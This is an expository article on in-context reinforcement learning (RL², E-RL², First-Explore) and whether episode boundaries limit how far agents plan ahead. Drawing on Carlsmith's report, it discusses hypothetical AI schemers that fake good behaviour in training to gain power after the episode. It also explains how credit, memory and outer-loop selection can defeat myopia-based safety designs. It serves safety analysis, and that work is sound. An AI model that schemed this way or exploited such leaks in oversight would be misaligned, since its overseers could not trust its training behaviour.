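# In-context reinforcement learners and optimization across episode boundaries

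## What an episode boundary separates

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Most such training splits the agent's experience into episodes, and the environment resets to a starting state at the end of each one. An episode can be one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot.

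Some training methods produce an agent that keeps learning from reward after its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, have stopped changing. The agent improves by using a record of past actions and rewards, held in its internal memory or its input text, and it can carry that record from one episode into the next. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. It matters for AI safety because several proposals depend on an agent having no reason to plan beyond the end of an episode.

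### An agent in a maze

One of the training tasks for such agents in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is simple and illustrates most of the basic terms. The agent stands in a randomly generated maze and has to find a target. It earns +1 for reaching the target and loses 0.001 when it hits a wall and 0.04 at every time step.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Duan and colleagues write it as $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the policy more broadly, letting it depend on the whole history of actions and observations so far. This definition suits an agent with memory, which may turn left at a junction today because it turned right there yesterday and hit a dead end.

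The return adds up the rewards of a run and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $T$ is the horizon, the step at which counting stops. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If $\gamma$ is 1, every reward up to the horizon counts in full; if it is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value; if it is 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the discount with a racing game in which each race is an episode and the only reward is a 1 at the finish line. Without a discount, a slow finish would be worth as much as a fast one. In the maze, the penalty of 0.04 per step already makes slower routes worth less. Ignoring discounting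 and collisions, an agent that needs 15 steps gets a return of 1 − 15 × 0.04 = 0.4, and an agent that needs 5 steps gets 0.8.

When an episode ends, the agent returns to a start position, but the maze's walls and target stay in place for several episodes. Duan and colleagues call such a series of episodes on one fixed task a trial, and each new trial uses a new maze.

Learning then happens at two speeds. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slowly, over a great many mazes. Within a trial the weights are fixed, and the network adapts through its hidden state, the internal activations it passes from one time step to the next. At each step it receives its view of the maze, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks whether the episode has just ended. The trained network, viewed as a learning algorithm, is the inner learner. Hoppmann and Scholz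 describe the same split for racing tracks in changing weather. The outer level learns how to drive, and a few episodes on a particular track show how slippery it is. In some of the methods they survey, those few episodes also change the weights by a handful of gradient steps, whereas an in-context learner adapts without changing its weights.

### Why the end of an episode looks like a safety limit

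Gaining influence usually takes effort now and brings reward later. An agent that hoards resources, or cultivates an overseer's trust in order to abuse it next month, diverts effort from its current task. If the reward would come after the episode ends, and the agent gives no weight to reward after that point, it has no reason to make the effort. An objective that gives no weight to reward after a stated point is called myopic. Some safety designs try to make agents myopic at the episode's end, in one case by sealing the agent off from the world until then.

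In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith (2023) is concerned with AI systems that behave well during training in order to get power afterwards. A schemer in this sense needs goals that extend past the episode, since it gives something up now for a benefit that comes after the episode ends. Confining a system's goals to the episode would remove this motive for faking good behaviour. It would not prevent harm that pays off before the reset, and a long enough episode leaves room for plenty of it.

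In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym training environments, tentatively predicted that episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete, partly because of how humans learn. A boundary can be permeable in several ways, which call for different remedies.

### What can cross

**Credit.** Improving a policy requires identifying which past actions led to an outcome. Leike and colleagues give the example of determining which moves won a Go match. Credit crosses an episode boundary when training uses reward from a later episode to judge an action in an earlier one.

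Suppose a trial has two episodes with the same starting point, and the target lies 15 steps away by the obvious route. In the first episode the agent can also spend 5 extra steps looking into a side passage, where it would see a shortcut that cuts the next run to 5 steps. Ignoring the passage brings 0.4 in each episode, 0.8 in all. Looking into it brings 0.2 and then 0.8, which makes 1.0. If training scores each episode by itself, the look is a mistake that costs 0.2. If training scores the trial, the look is the better choice. More generally, if rewards in the second episode carry a weight $w$, looking pays when

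$$0.2 + 0.8w > 0.4 + 0.4w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above one half. Duan and colleagues chose to score the trial: their objective is the total discounted reward over all its episodes. They wanted the agent to explore early and profit later, so for them credit that crosses the boundary was the whole point.

**Memory.** The shortcut helps in the second episode only if the agent remembers it. Duan and colleagues therefore keep the network's hidden state between episodes and discard it between trials.

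Memory by itself gives the agent no reason to look for the shortcut. Suppose an agent remembers everything, but its training scored each episode separately. If it stumbles on the shortcut in the first episode, it will use it in the second, because doing so raises the second episode's return. But it has no incentive to use 5 steps of the first episode to find it. An agent can remember earlier episodes without valuing later ones, and vice versa.

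**Carried-over state.** A reset may fail to restore everything that the agent changed. Suppose the side passage leads to a door that stays open once the agent has opened it. A later episode then benefits even if the agent has completely forgotten the first one. A designer can usually prevent this in simulation because, as Leike and colleagues point out, the worst that can happen is that someone terminates the program and restarts it from an initial state. In real tasks, restarting the agent would not undo some of the harms they mention, such as an email that a personal assistant should never have written or a robot's damage to its own hardware.

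Whether training reinforces an action that helps only in a later episode depends on the algorithm. Suppose an agent gives up some reward in episode one to open a door that makes episode two go better, and each update counts only the reward from the episode just finished. The first update makes door-opening less likely because it lowered the return. The second strengthens actions taken during episode two, which don't include opening the door. Carlsmith calls his understanding "too-hazy", but after talking to several people who know more about reinforcement learning than he does, he thinks that at least some algorithms behave like this and that it may well be the default. He also describes a way door-opening could still be reinforced. An agent that can't tell whether it has started in a good episode or a bad one will get more reward than it expected in the good one, and the update may then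 strengthen its whole way of behaving, including the habit that made the episode good. Experiments with simple agents that can cooperate with their own future selves have produced different results for different algorithms.

**Selection by a further outer loop.** Training often has more than one layer. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example, which he credits to Mark Xu, in which a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, updates them along the way with an ordinary algorithm, and then keeps the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent can sacrifice reward in early games to do better in the last one, this selection favours agents that do, even though no single update compared one game with another. Researchers who try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work add a similar loop. Carlsmith expects such loops often to exert weaker pressure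 than gradient descent, which adjusts the weights directly, and he sets the researchers' loop aside as too weak to matter much for his purposes. His judgement about the strength of these loops would need checking wherever selection is frequent and strict.

### How far back and how far ahead

Because of these channels, it is risky to speak of an agent as having a single horizon. The credit horizon is how far ahead rewards count when an action is scored in training. The memory horizon is how far back the agent can draw on experience when choosing an action. In the maze set-up of Duan and colleagues, both span exactly one trial, so they are easy to confuse, but they can easily differ in other systems. For example, a chatbot that keeps notes on a year of conversations, but was trained with each reply scored on its own, would have a memory horizon of a year and a credit horizon of one reply.

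Neither of them determines what the agent will do. An agent's effective horizon is how far ahead a reward can lie and still lead the agent to give up reward now, and it can only be measured from the agent's behaviour. An agent whose training scored whole trials may still not have learned that the side passage is worth a look, in which case its effective horizon is shorter than its credit horizon. It can also be longer, if some other loop favoured patience or if the agent picked up a goal that reaches further than its rewards did. A detour alone is not enough evidence, because agents wander into side passages for many reasons. A fair test gives the agent the same chance to give up reward to look down the side passage, once with a later episode to come and once without, and checks whether its choice changes. The test only works if the agent can tell the two situations apart.

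The effective horizon is what ultimately matters for a safety design, but designers set the credit horizon, often by choosing what to call an episode.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a chess game or a chat, that the developer has decided to call an episode and gives reward at the end of. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. More exactly, for an action taken at a given moment, it is the later period that training would actively punish the model for failing to optimize.

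His example is a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode in that run can last at most six months. No gradient (adjustment to the weights) can have depended on what an action caused more than six months later, because training was over by then. The episode may also be much shorter. A developer who calls each ten-minute task in that run an episode hopes that the incentivized episode is ten minutes long too, but we can tell from the run's dates only that it is no longer than six months.

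The two often coincide because developers tend to choose units that end with a reward, between which the environment resets, and whose actions have no obvious way of affecting other units. But calling a unit an episode doesn't establish that it has these properties, so somebody has to check each one against the training process. Carlsmith warns that a developer might call a language model's prediction of a single token (a word or piece of a word) an episode and conclude that training never pushes the model to think further ahead. As Carlsmith understands it, training with the standard transformer architecture does give the model an incentive to spend some of its computation at one token on work that helps with later ones.

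He also stresses that the incentivized episode does not limit the time horizon of the goals a model may learn. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time and score just as well.

A long comment under the post objects that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith had defined it as the unit of time beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care. The commenter replies that a definition cannot guarantee this. A developer can know which events *do the incentivizing*, since only what happens within the episode feeds into the updates, but which concerns those updates build into the model is a separate question. The commenter therefore thinks "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. As an example, the commenter imagines a developer who can read a network's internals very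 well and rewards any internal pattern that indicates caring about the time after some date. Every reward arrives before that date, yet the process trains the model to care about what comes after it. If the definition implies that such training does not "directly pressure" the model toward that concern, the commenter considers the definition broken. The commenter also argues that it doesn't matter whether the pressure is direct, since someone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever one they are adjusting. Pressure toward longer-term goals requires only that models which do well within the episode are more likely to have such goals.

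Carlsmith had already granted part of this. He discusses a company that gives a model short-term rewards for actions that look likely to maximize long-term profit, and admits that it is "more natural" to say that training directly pressures that model toward the long-term goal. He still classes the goal as beyond the episode, because the gradients never respond to the actual long-term profits. He likewise leaves out cases where a supervisor rewards an action based on its predicted later consequences, though he notes that this is one way short episodes could produce a long-horizon optimizer. He also says that a precise definition might get tricky.

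As of September 2025, nobody had replied to the comment under the post. The comment seems right about the words "by definition", which are stronger than the concept supports. The concept supports a narrower causal claim, that consequences arriving after a certain time had no influence on the updates. This claim concerns the credit horizon, and a developer can check it by tracing which rewards feed into which updates, including those of any outer loop. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained within that span will care only about that span. The commenter allows that the practical difference may be slight if pressure toward longer goals only changes from impossible by definition to rare.

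## RL², a recurrent network rewarded over several episodes

The maze agent comes from RL², a training method that uses reinforcement learning to produce another reinforcement learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues wanted agents that learn from less experience. The Atari agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player needed about two hours. Duan and colleagues attributed the gap largely to the agents' lack of prior knowledge, so they built that knowledge in beforehand by training on many related tasks.

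### One trial, step by step

Each trial begins by sampling a task, which is a Markov decision process, meaning a set of states and actions in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The method needs only a way to sample tasks, not a description of the whole collection. The trial then runs for a fixed number of episodes, $n$, each from a newly sampled start state.

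In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the policy sees only the state. The RL² policy receives the reward as well. In symbols, its input at each step is the new state $s_{t+1}$, the last action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the end-of-episode flag $d_t$. From this input and its hidden state $h_{t+1}$, the recurrent network computes a new hidden state and the next action:

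$$(s_{t+1}, a_t, r_t, d_t;\; h_{t+1}) \;\longrightarrow\; (h_{t+2},\; a_{t+1})$$

The hidden state persists through every episode reset until the trial ends. Duan and colleagues tried networks that cleared part of it at each episode boundary, but found no improvement.

The outer loop is a standard algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, which adjusts the weights to raise the return of the whole trial. For $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each, that return is

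$$\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^t \, r_t,$$

where $t$ keeps counting through the resets. The experiments set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reset takes no more off a later reward than any other time step does. How tightly two episodes are tied together then depends on how long they last. If an episode is a single step, a reward in the next one keeps 99% of its weight. In the maze, where an episode can run to 250 steps, a reward 250 steps away keeps about 8%.

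Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently developed the same method and acknowledged Duan and colleagues' work as parallel to theirs. They also fed the last action and reward back into a recurrent network. When they withheld the reward from the inputs, performance on their first bandit tasks fell to chance, as one would expect if the network learns each task from that input. They stressed that the learned procedure can differ considerably from the algorithm used to train the network. In one experiment, the arms' payouts drifted slowly in some runs and changed abruptly in others. With its weights frozen, the network behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the runs with abrupt changes.

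### Two arms, two episodes

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot-machine arms whose payouts it doesn't know. Suppose each trial has two episodes of one pull each. A safe arm always pays 0.5. The other arm pays 1 on every pull in 40% of trials and nothing in the rest, and the agent can find out which kind of trial it is in only by pulling that arm.

A single pull of the unknown arm yields 0.4 on average, which is less than the safe arm's 0.5. But an agent that pulls the unknown arm first can use the result to choose its second pull. With probability 0.4 the arm is good, and the agent pulls it again for another 1. Otherwise it switches to the safe arm for 0.5. The second pull then yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so exploring first earns 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for pulling the safe arm twice.

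If the agent's memory is wiped between the two pulls, it can no longer tell how the first one went. The best it can do on the second pull is the safe 0.5, so exploring first earns only 0.9, less than the 1.0 from pulling the safe arm twice. Training would therefore steer the agent to the safe arm, even though the objective still counts the reward from both pulls.

The agent also stops exploring if earlier pulls get no credit for later rewards. Suppose that it remembers everything but training scores each pull on its own. The first pull is then a choice between 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent plays safe and its memory never contains anything useful. In this example, the agent has an incentive to explore only if it remembers earlier pulls and training credits those pulls for later rewards.

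Credit can also be weakened without being cut. If a reward in the second episode carries a weight $w$, exploring pays when

$$0.4 + 0.7w > 0.5 + 0.5w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.5. With three episodes, and a weight of $w^2$ on the third, the condition becomes $0.2(w + w^2) > 0.1$, which holds above about 0.37. The threshold drops because the agent pays for the information once and uses it in every later episode. It doesn't drop to zero, however. Even with an endless series of episodes, exploring pays only if $w$ exceeds one third.

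These thresholds depend on the rewards. If the unknown arm instead gives a reward of 10 in 4% of trials and nothing in the rest, its average is still 0.4, but an agent that explored can now expect 0.88 from the second pull. With two episodes, exploring is then worthwhile once $w$ passes about 0.26. A designer who shrinks $w$ to discourage cross-episode planning would therefore need to know the largest possible reward to tell whether $w$ was small enough.

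### What the trained networks did

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose arms pay 1 or 0, with each arm's chance of paying drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every pull counted as an episode. They compared the network with several hand-designed strategies, including the Gittins index and greedy, on 1,000 problems per setting. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its likely payout with the value of learning more about it. Choosing the arm with the highest score is optimal when pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted. Greedy chooses the arm with the best estimated payout. It uses everything it has seen but never accepts a lower expected payout to learn more, so it behaves like the agent above that has a full memory and no credit from later episodes.

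| Pulls and arms | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform the Gittins index in short runs because the index is designed for infinitely long runs, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. The 10-pull result is weak evidence of planning across episodes, since Greedy also scores 6.6. In the 100-pull setting, Greedy falls more than six points behind RL², which is hard to explain unless the network gives up some early reward to get more later.

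In the largest setting, RL² scores 36 points above Greedy and 25 below the Gittins index. To find the bottleneck, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, and it matched that strategy's score. So the network could represent the better behaviour, but the outer loop had failed to find it. The discount may be part of the reason, although they did not test this. At 0.99 per step, the 500th pull has less than 1% of the weight of the first, while the final score counts every pull equally.

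The next set of tasks had ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps, with transitions and average rewards drawn at random for each trial. Over 10 episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best competing method, which adds a bonus for visiting rarely seen states and actions. Over 50 episodes its lead was smaller (936.1 against 930.7), and over 100 episodes it was behind, with 1913.7 against 1973.9 for an optimistic form of posterior sampling, which guesses what the task is and acts on the guess for an episode. Duan and colleagues think the advantage over 10 episodes comes from exploiting sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the whole task, and a network trained on trials of that length can learn to stop exploring early. They attribute the deficit over 100 episodes to a harder problem for the outer loop. The discount may be partly responsible here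 too, because in a trial of 1,000 steps about 99% of the total weight falls on the first 46 episodes.

In the mazes, the agent saw only images. It trained on small mazes, five cells by five, with two episodes per trial, and Duan and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 new layouts. Successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second episode took no more steps than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes. In mazes of nine cells by nine, larger than any it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps, and the share fell to 71.4%. Sometimes the agent lost track of the target's position and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

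The shorter second runs are good evidence of memory, but they don't show that the agent sacrificed anything in the first episode to do better in the second, because it had to search for the target anyway to earn the first episode's reward. A network that kept its memory but trained on each episode separately might well show a similar drop. The side passage that leads to a shortcut would distinguish the two cases, because exploring it uses up steps in the first episode and has no benefit until the next.

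Wang and colleagues built a bandit problem with this structure. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicates which arm gives 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields 0.55 on average, 0.85 less than the 1.4 expected from a random pull among the other ten. But an agent that does so and uses the information can expect 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 in total, while searching the ten arms one by one and staying with the 5 once found yields about 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once, at the start, and then went straight to the arm that gave 5.

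This is the clearest behavioural evidence here, since neither luck nor curiosity about ordinary arms would produce it. Whether it counts as planning across episodes depends on how "episode" is defined. Duan and colleagues would count each of the five pulls as an episode, while Wang and colleagues count all five as one.

### One long problem with a hidden part

The mathematics supports the second way of counting. An agent in the middle of a trial faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which some of the state is hidden from the agent. Here the hidden part is which task it is in. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the full state as the pair $(\mathcal{M}^i, s_t)$, where $\mathcal{M}^i$ is the task and $s_t$ is the ordinary state within it. The agent observes $s_t$, its previous action and its previous reward.

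On this account, the end of a maze run is an ordinary transition in which the agent moves from the target square to a start square and the hidden task stays the same. An episode of the larger problem is therefore a whole trial, which ends only when a new task is drawn. Duan and colleagues describe their method in the same way and trace the idea to control theory of 1960, in which a controller must steer a system while learning about it.

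The best policy in such a problem depends on the history so far, or on some summary that keeps everything relevant in it. One such summary is a belief, a probability for each task the agent might be in. Adding the belief to the state gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, write as

$$s_t^+ = (s_t, b_t), \qquad b_t = p(R, T \mid \tau_{:t}).$$

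Here $b_t$ is the probability distribution over reward rules $R$ and transition rules $T$, given the agent's experience $\tau$ up to time $t$. A reset restores $s_t$ but does not change $b_t$. If the goal is for the agent to do well over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the enlarged problem has a horizon of $N \times H$ steps.

The two-arm example becomes a short calculation in this form. Let $V_k(b)$ be the best expected reward with $k$ pulls left and a belief $b$ that the unknown arm is good. With one pull left, $V_1(0.4) = \max(0.5,\; 0.4) = 0.5$, and the agent plays safe. With two left,

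$$V_2(0.4) = \max\big(0.5 + V_1(0.4),\;\; 0.4 + 0.4\,V_1(1) + 0.6\,V_1(0)\big) = \max(1.0,\; 1.1) = 1.1,$$

and it explores. The belief is the same in both cases and only the number of pulls left has changed. A policy that solves the enlarged problem exactly is Bayes-optimal. It explores, as Zintgraf and colleagues put it, "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon". In their example, an agent must find a goal hidden somewhere in a grid, over six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal strategy sweeps the possible cells in order and, from the second episode on, does as well as an agent that knew the goal's position from the start. Posterior sampling, which picks one possible position, walks there and then picks another, needs all six.

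Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is infeasible for most interesting tasks, and training a network with RL² avoids this computation. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the trial's return, so a network that maximizes this return perfectly must behave Bayes-optimally, even if nobody built an explicit belief into it. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), this requires a sufficiently expressive network and training that finds the global optimum.

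### How close real networks come

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on tasks simple enough for the optimal answer to be known. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. Each trial lasted 20 steps. They trained ten recurrent networks per task and compared the networks' behaviour with the Bayes-optimal agent's. For predictions, they measured how far apart the two agents' predicted probabilities were. For bandits, they compared rewards, because different policies can be equally good.

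On both kinds of task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. These results give some reason to expect trained networks to behave as the two-arm calculation predicts, at least in small problems.

Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the recurrent networks reach their answers in a similar way to the Bayes-optimal agent. They trained a second, smaller network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated state produced the right output. Translating from the recurrent network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable. They suspect that the recurrent networks keep more information than they need. For example, a Bayesian coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads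 as after tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter, while the network may be in two different states. On the bandits, even untrained networks had internal states that translated well, apparently because a large random network records nearly everything it receives, so the match in outputs is stronger evidence than the match in states.

Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not automatically carry over to harder tasks, where the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy or training may stop short of it. Hoppmann and Scholz report that RL² does poorly on several simulated-robot benchmarks, improving a little at first and then hardly at all. But on one robot-running benchmark, with tasks somewhat unlike those in training, it did much better than a well-known method that adapts by gradient steps. RL² earned a reward of around −150, while the other method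 reached −400 at best. Hoppmann and Scholz could not determine why RL² did better.

Bayes-optimality also has drawbacks. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. In the two-arm example, exploring leaves the agent with a total of 0.5 in 60% of trials, half of what it could have had for certain, but it still explores because the average is higher. It also keeps acting on the odds from training. If the unknown arm is good in only 20% of trials after training, exploring first earns 0.8 on average, while playing safe still earns 1.0. The network will keep exploring, because the 40% figure is built into its weights and the wipe between trials removes any evidence against it.

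### Is the trial just the real episode?

On a deflationary reading, the trial is the real episode and the maze runs are stages within it. The network would then plan only up to the end of the trial, so RL² would cross no episode boundary that matters.

Usage in the field gives it some support. Wang and colleagues call the whole run on one task an episode and reset the network's memory at its end. Mikulik and colleagues do the same with their 20-step runs. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups the runs on one task into a "meta-episode", and Hoppmann and Scholz use the same word for RL². In Carlsmith's terms, the maze run is the intuitive episode and the trial is the incentivized episode.

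Each of these channels closes at the end of a trial. The researchers discard the hidden state, so no memory passes to the next trial. They draw the next task independently, so nothing the agent did to the last maze can help or hurt it in the next. The return stops there too. Wang and colleagues define the objective as the sum of rewards over all steps in all episodes, but no credit passes between tasks. While the weights stay the same, an action on one task can't affect the rewards on the next, so the sum splits into separate sums, one per task.

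These experiments also involved selection by a further outer loop. Duan and colleagues took their maze figures from the best training run, and Wang and colleagues averaged the top five of 100 settings in their first bandit experiments. Such selection could in principle favour networks that sacrifice reward in one trial to gain more in another, but only if one trial can affect another. Here the tasks were independent and memory was wiped between trials, so the selection could only favour networks that score well within trials.

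So for RL² as published, the deflationary reading is right about training, but it doesn't make the end of a maze run a limit on planning. The run looks like an episode, since the agent reaches a goal and gets its reward, the environment resets, and the network receives a flag marking the end as an input. Someone who inspected only the maze program could not tell whether the agent had a reason to plan past the reset. That depends on when the training code clears the hidden state and over what span it adds up the rewards. In the two-arm example, changing either setting turns an exploring agent into a safe one, even though the arms stay the same.

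The reading also sets no limit on the length of a trial. Duan and colleagues used the same method to train on trials of 10 pulls and trials of 500. If "the real episode" means whatever span the rewards are summed over, then almost by definition training doesn't reward planning beyond it, and a developer still has to find out how long that span is. The sum may also weight early episodes differently from later ones. Beck and colleagues' general objective lets a designer leave out the first few episodes, so that rewards lost to exploring in them don't lower the sum.

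After training, the boundary between trials holds only if someone clears the hidden state; otherwise the network keeps running with its memory intact. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on two episodes and then let it continue for five. Its runs in small mazes averaged 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps in episodes three to five, slightly longer than in the second episode but still much shorter than in the first. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on 20 steps and ran them for 30, and the networks stayed close to optimal. In both cases the memory horizon extended past the length of the training trial. The effective horizon may not have changed, because a network can use what it already remembers without giving up reward. To measure the effective horizon, one could train a network on trials of a single pull, keep its hidden state for ten pulls in a row, and see whether it ever tries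 the unknown arm. Neither paper reports such a test.

The effect of the opposite change, making the trial shorter after training, can be predicted without an experiment. Suppose a network has learned to explore first in two-pull trials and is then deployed with its memory wiped after every pull. Each pull begins with the same weights, blank hidden state and placeholder inputs as the start of a training trial, so the network behaves as it did then. It pulls the unknown arm every time and earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. It gives up reward for information that it can't carry into a second pull. Wiping the memory stops the agent from using what it learned on earlier pulls, but only further training would stop it from sacrificing reward to explore.

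## How far the learned horizon reaches, in E-RL², First-Explore and the Adaptive Agent

On the eleven-arm bandit, Wang and colleagues' network learned to give up reward early to earn more later. But on other tasks, the same kind of training has produced agents that hardly explore. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing which rewards count. A large agent from DeepMind also provides a direct test of whether a network explores more when more episodes remain.

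### Ignoring the reward from early episodes

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested RL² on Krazy World, a grid where some squares give a reward, some kill the agent, and others make it slide or teleport it. The colours that mark these squares and the effects of the movement commands can change with each new task, so the agent has to work out the rules before it can collect much reward. The RL² agents did poorly. Stadie and colleagues observed that they found a single goal square and then stopped exploring, although reaching a goal does not end the episode and a grid can contain several goals.

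Their remedy, E-RL², divides each trial into exploratory episodes and later episodes that count. The network still receives every reward as an input, so it can learn from what happens in the exploratory episodes. But when the outer loop computes the return, it sets the rewards from those episodes to zero:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j \, r_j \, \chi_E(x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th step of the trial, and $\chi_E$ is 0 during an exploratory episode and 1 otherwise.

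An action in the first episode therefore gets credit only for rewards that arrive after a reset, which is the reverse of a myopic objective. The objective also no longer limits how much reward the agent can give up in that episode to explore. In the maze example, looking into the side passage reduced the first episode's reward by 0.2. An E-RL² agent would have a reason to look even if this reduced it by 20, because the objective doesn't count that loss.

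Stadie and colleagues gave each agent three exploratory episodes in a new environment, then scored it on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² achieved the best final score on Krazy World. It needed about 14 million training steps to overtake the next-best method, which adapts by gradient steps instead of memory. On a second set of tasks, 20-by-20 mazes, RL² found the goal only sporadically, while E-RL² solved many of them.

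The scoring favours E-RL² somewhat, because it trained only for reward in the later episodes, whereas RL² trained for reward in all of them. An agent that sensibly collected some reward early on could therefore score lower. That is probably not the whole explanation, though, since finding more goals would also have raised the RL² agents' total reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that dropping rewards leaves the outer loop with fewer rewards to learn from, although it may help when pursuing immediate reward discourages exploration.

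### How training can drive exploration out

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, explain why an agent might stop exploring even though its training objective includes every later reward. A network starts training with random weights and cannot yet use what it discovers. If exploring means giving up immediate reward, it therefore lowers the total reward, and training makes it rarer. Without exploring, the network has no discoveries to practise using, so it never learns to use them well enough to make exploring worthwhile.

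The two-arm example shows how much skill this can take. Suppose a network pulls the unknown arm first, and then makes the right second pull with probability $q$. The right pull is to repeat the unknown arm if it paid and to switch to the safe arm if it didn't. The expected total is

$$0.4 + 0.4\,\big(q + 0.5(1-q)\big) + 0.6\,(0.5q) = 0.6 + 0.5q.$$

A network that explores on its first pull and picks its second at random gets 0.85 on average, while playing safe twice gets 1.0. Exploring is better only if the probability $q$ of making the right second pull is above 80%. E-RL² doesn't count the first pull's reward, so exploring gets $0.2 + 0.5q$ and playing safe gets 0.5. The threshold falls to 60%, so exploring becomes worthwhile sooner, but the network still has to choose better than chance.

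Norman and Clune built three families of tasks in which trying something new lowers reward on average. The first is a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the average rewards of the other nine are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A single pull of an untried arm therefore has a lower expected reward than a pull of the fixed arm, but the best of the nine usually gives far more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the fixed arm and scored exactly 50.

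The second is a dark room of nine by nine squares, in which the agent observes only its own coordinates. The room contains eight hidden objects worth between −4 and 2 points each, and the agent has ten episodes of nine steps. An unknown object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, and those are worth 1 on average. If the agent tries an object and then returns to it $n$ times whenever it turns out to be positive, it can expect

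$$-1 + \frac{n}{3}.$$

Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can return more than three times afterwards. With nine episodes left, an agent that returns less than a third of the time is better off not moving. RL² learned to stay almost still, and so did VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues' method that keeps an explicit belief about the task.

The third is a set of walled mazes with three reward sites. Each site has a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can collect from only one site per episode. Over four episodes, a perfect agent would earn at most 0.64 on average. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned zero in every evaluation.

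For the first two families, Norman and Clune also made a version in which exploring does not require giving up reward early on. In the bandit problem they lowered the fixed arm's payout to zero, and in the dark room they made every object worth between 0 and 2. The table shows the average total reward. HyperX gives the agent a bonus for visiting new states and gradually reduces this bonus to zero over training.

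| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Dark room, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Dark room, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Walled maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

They left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither performed well on either version.

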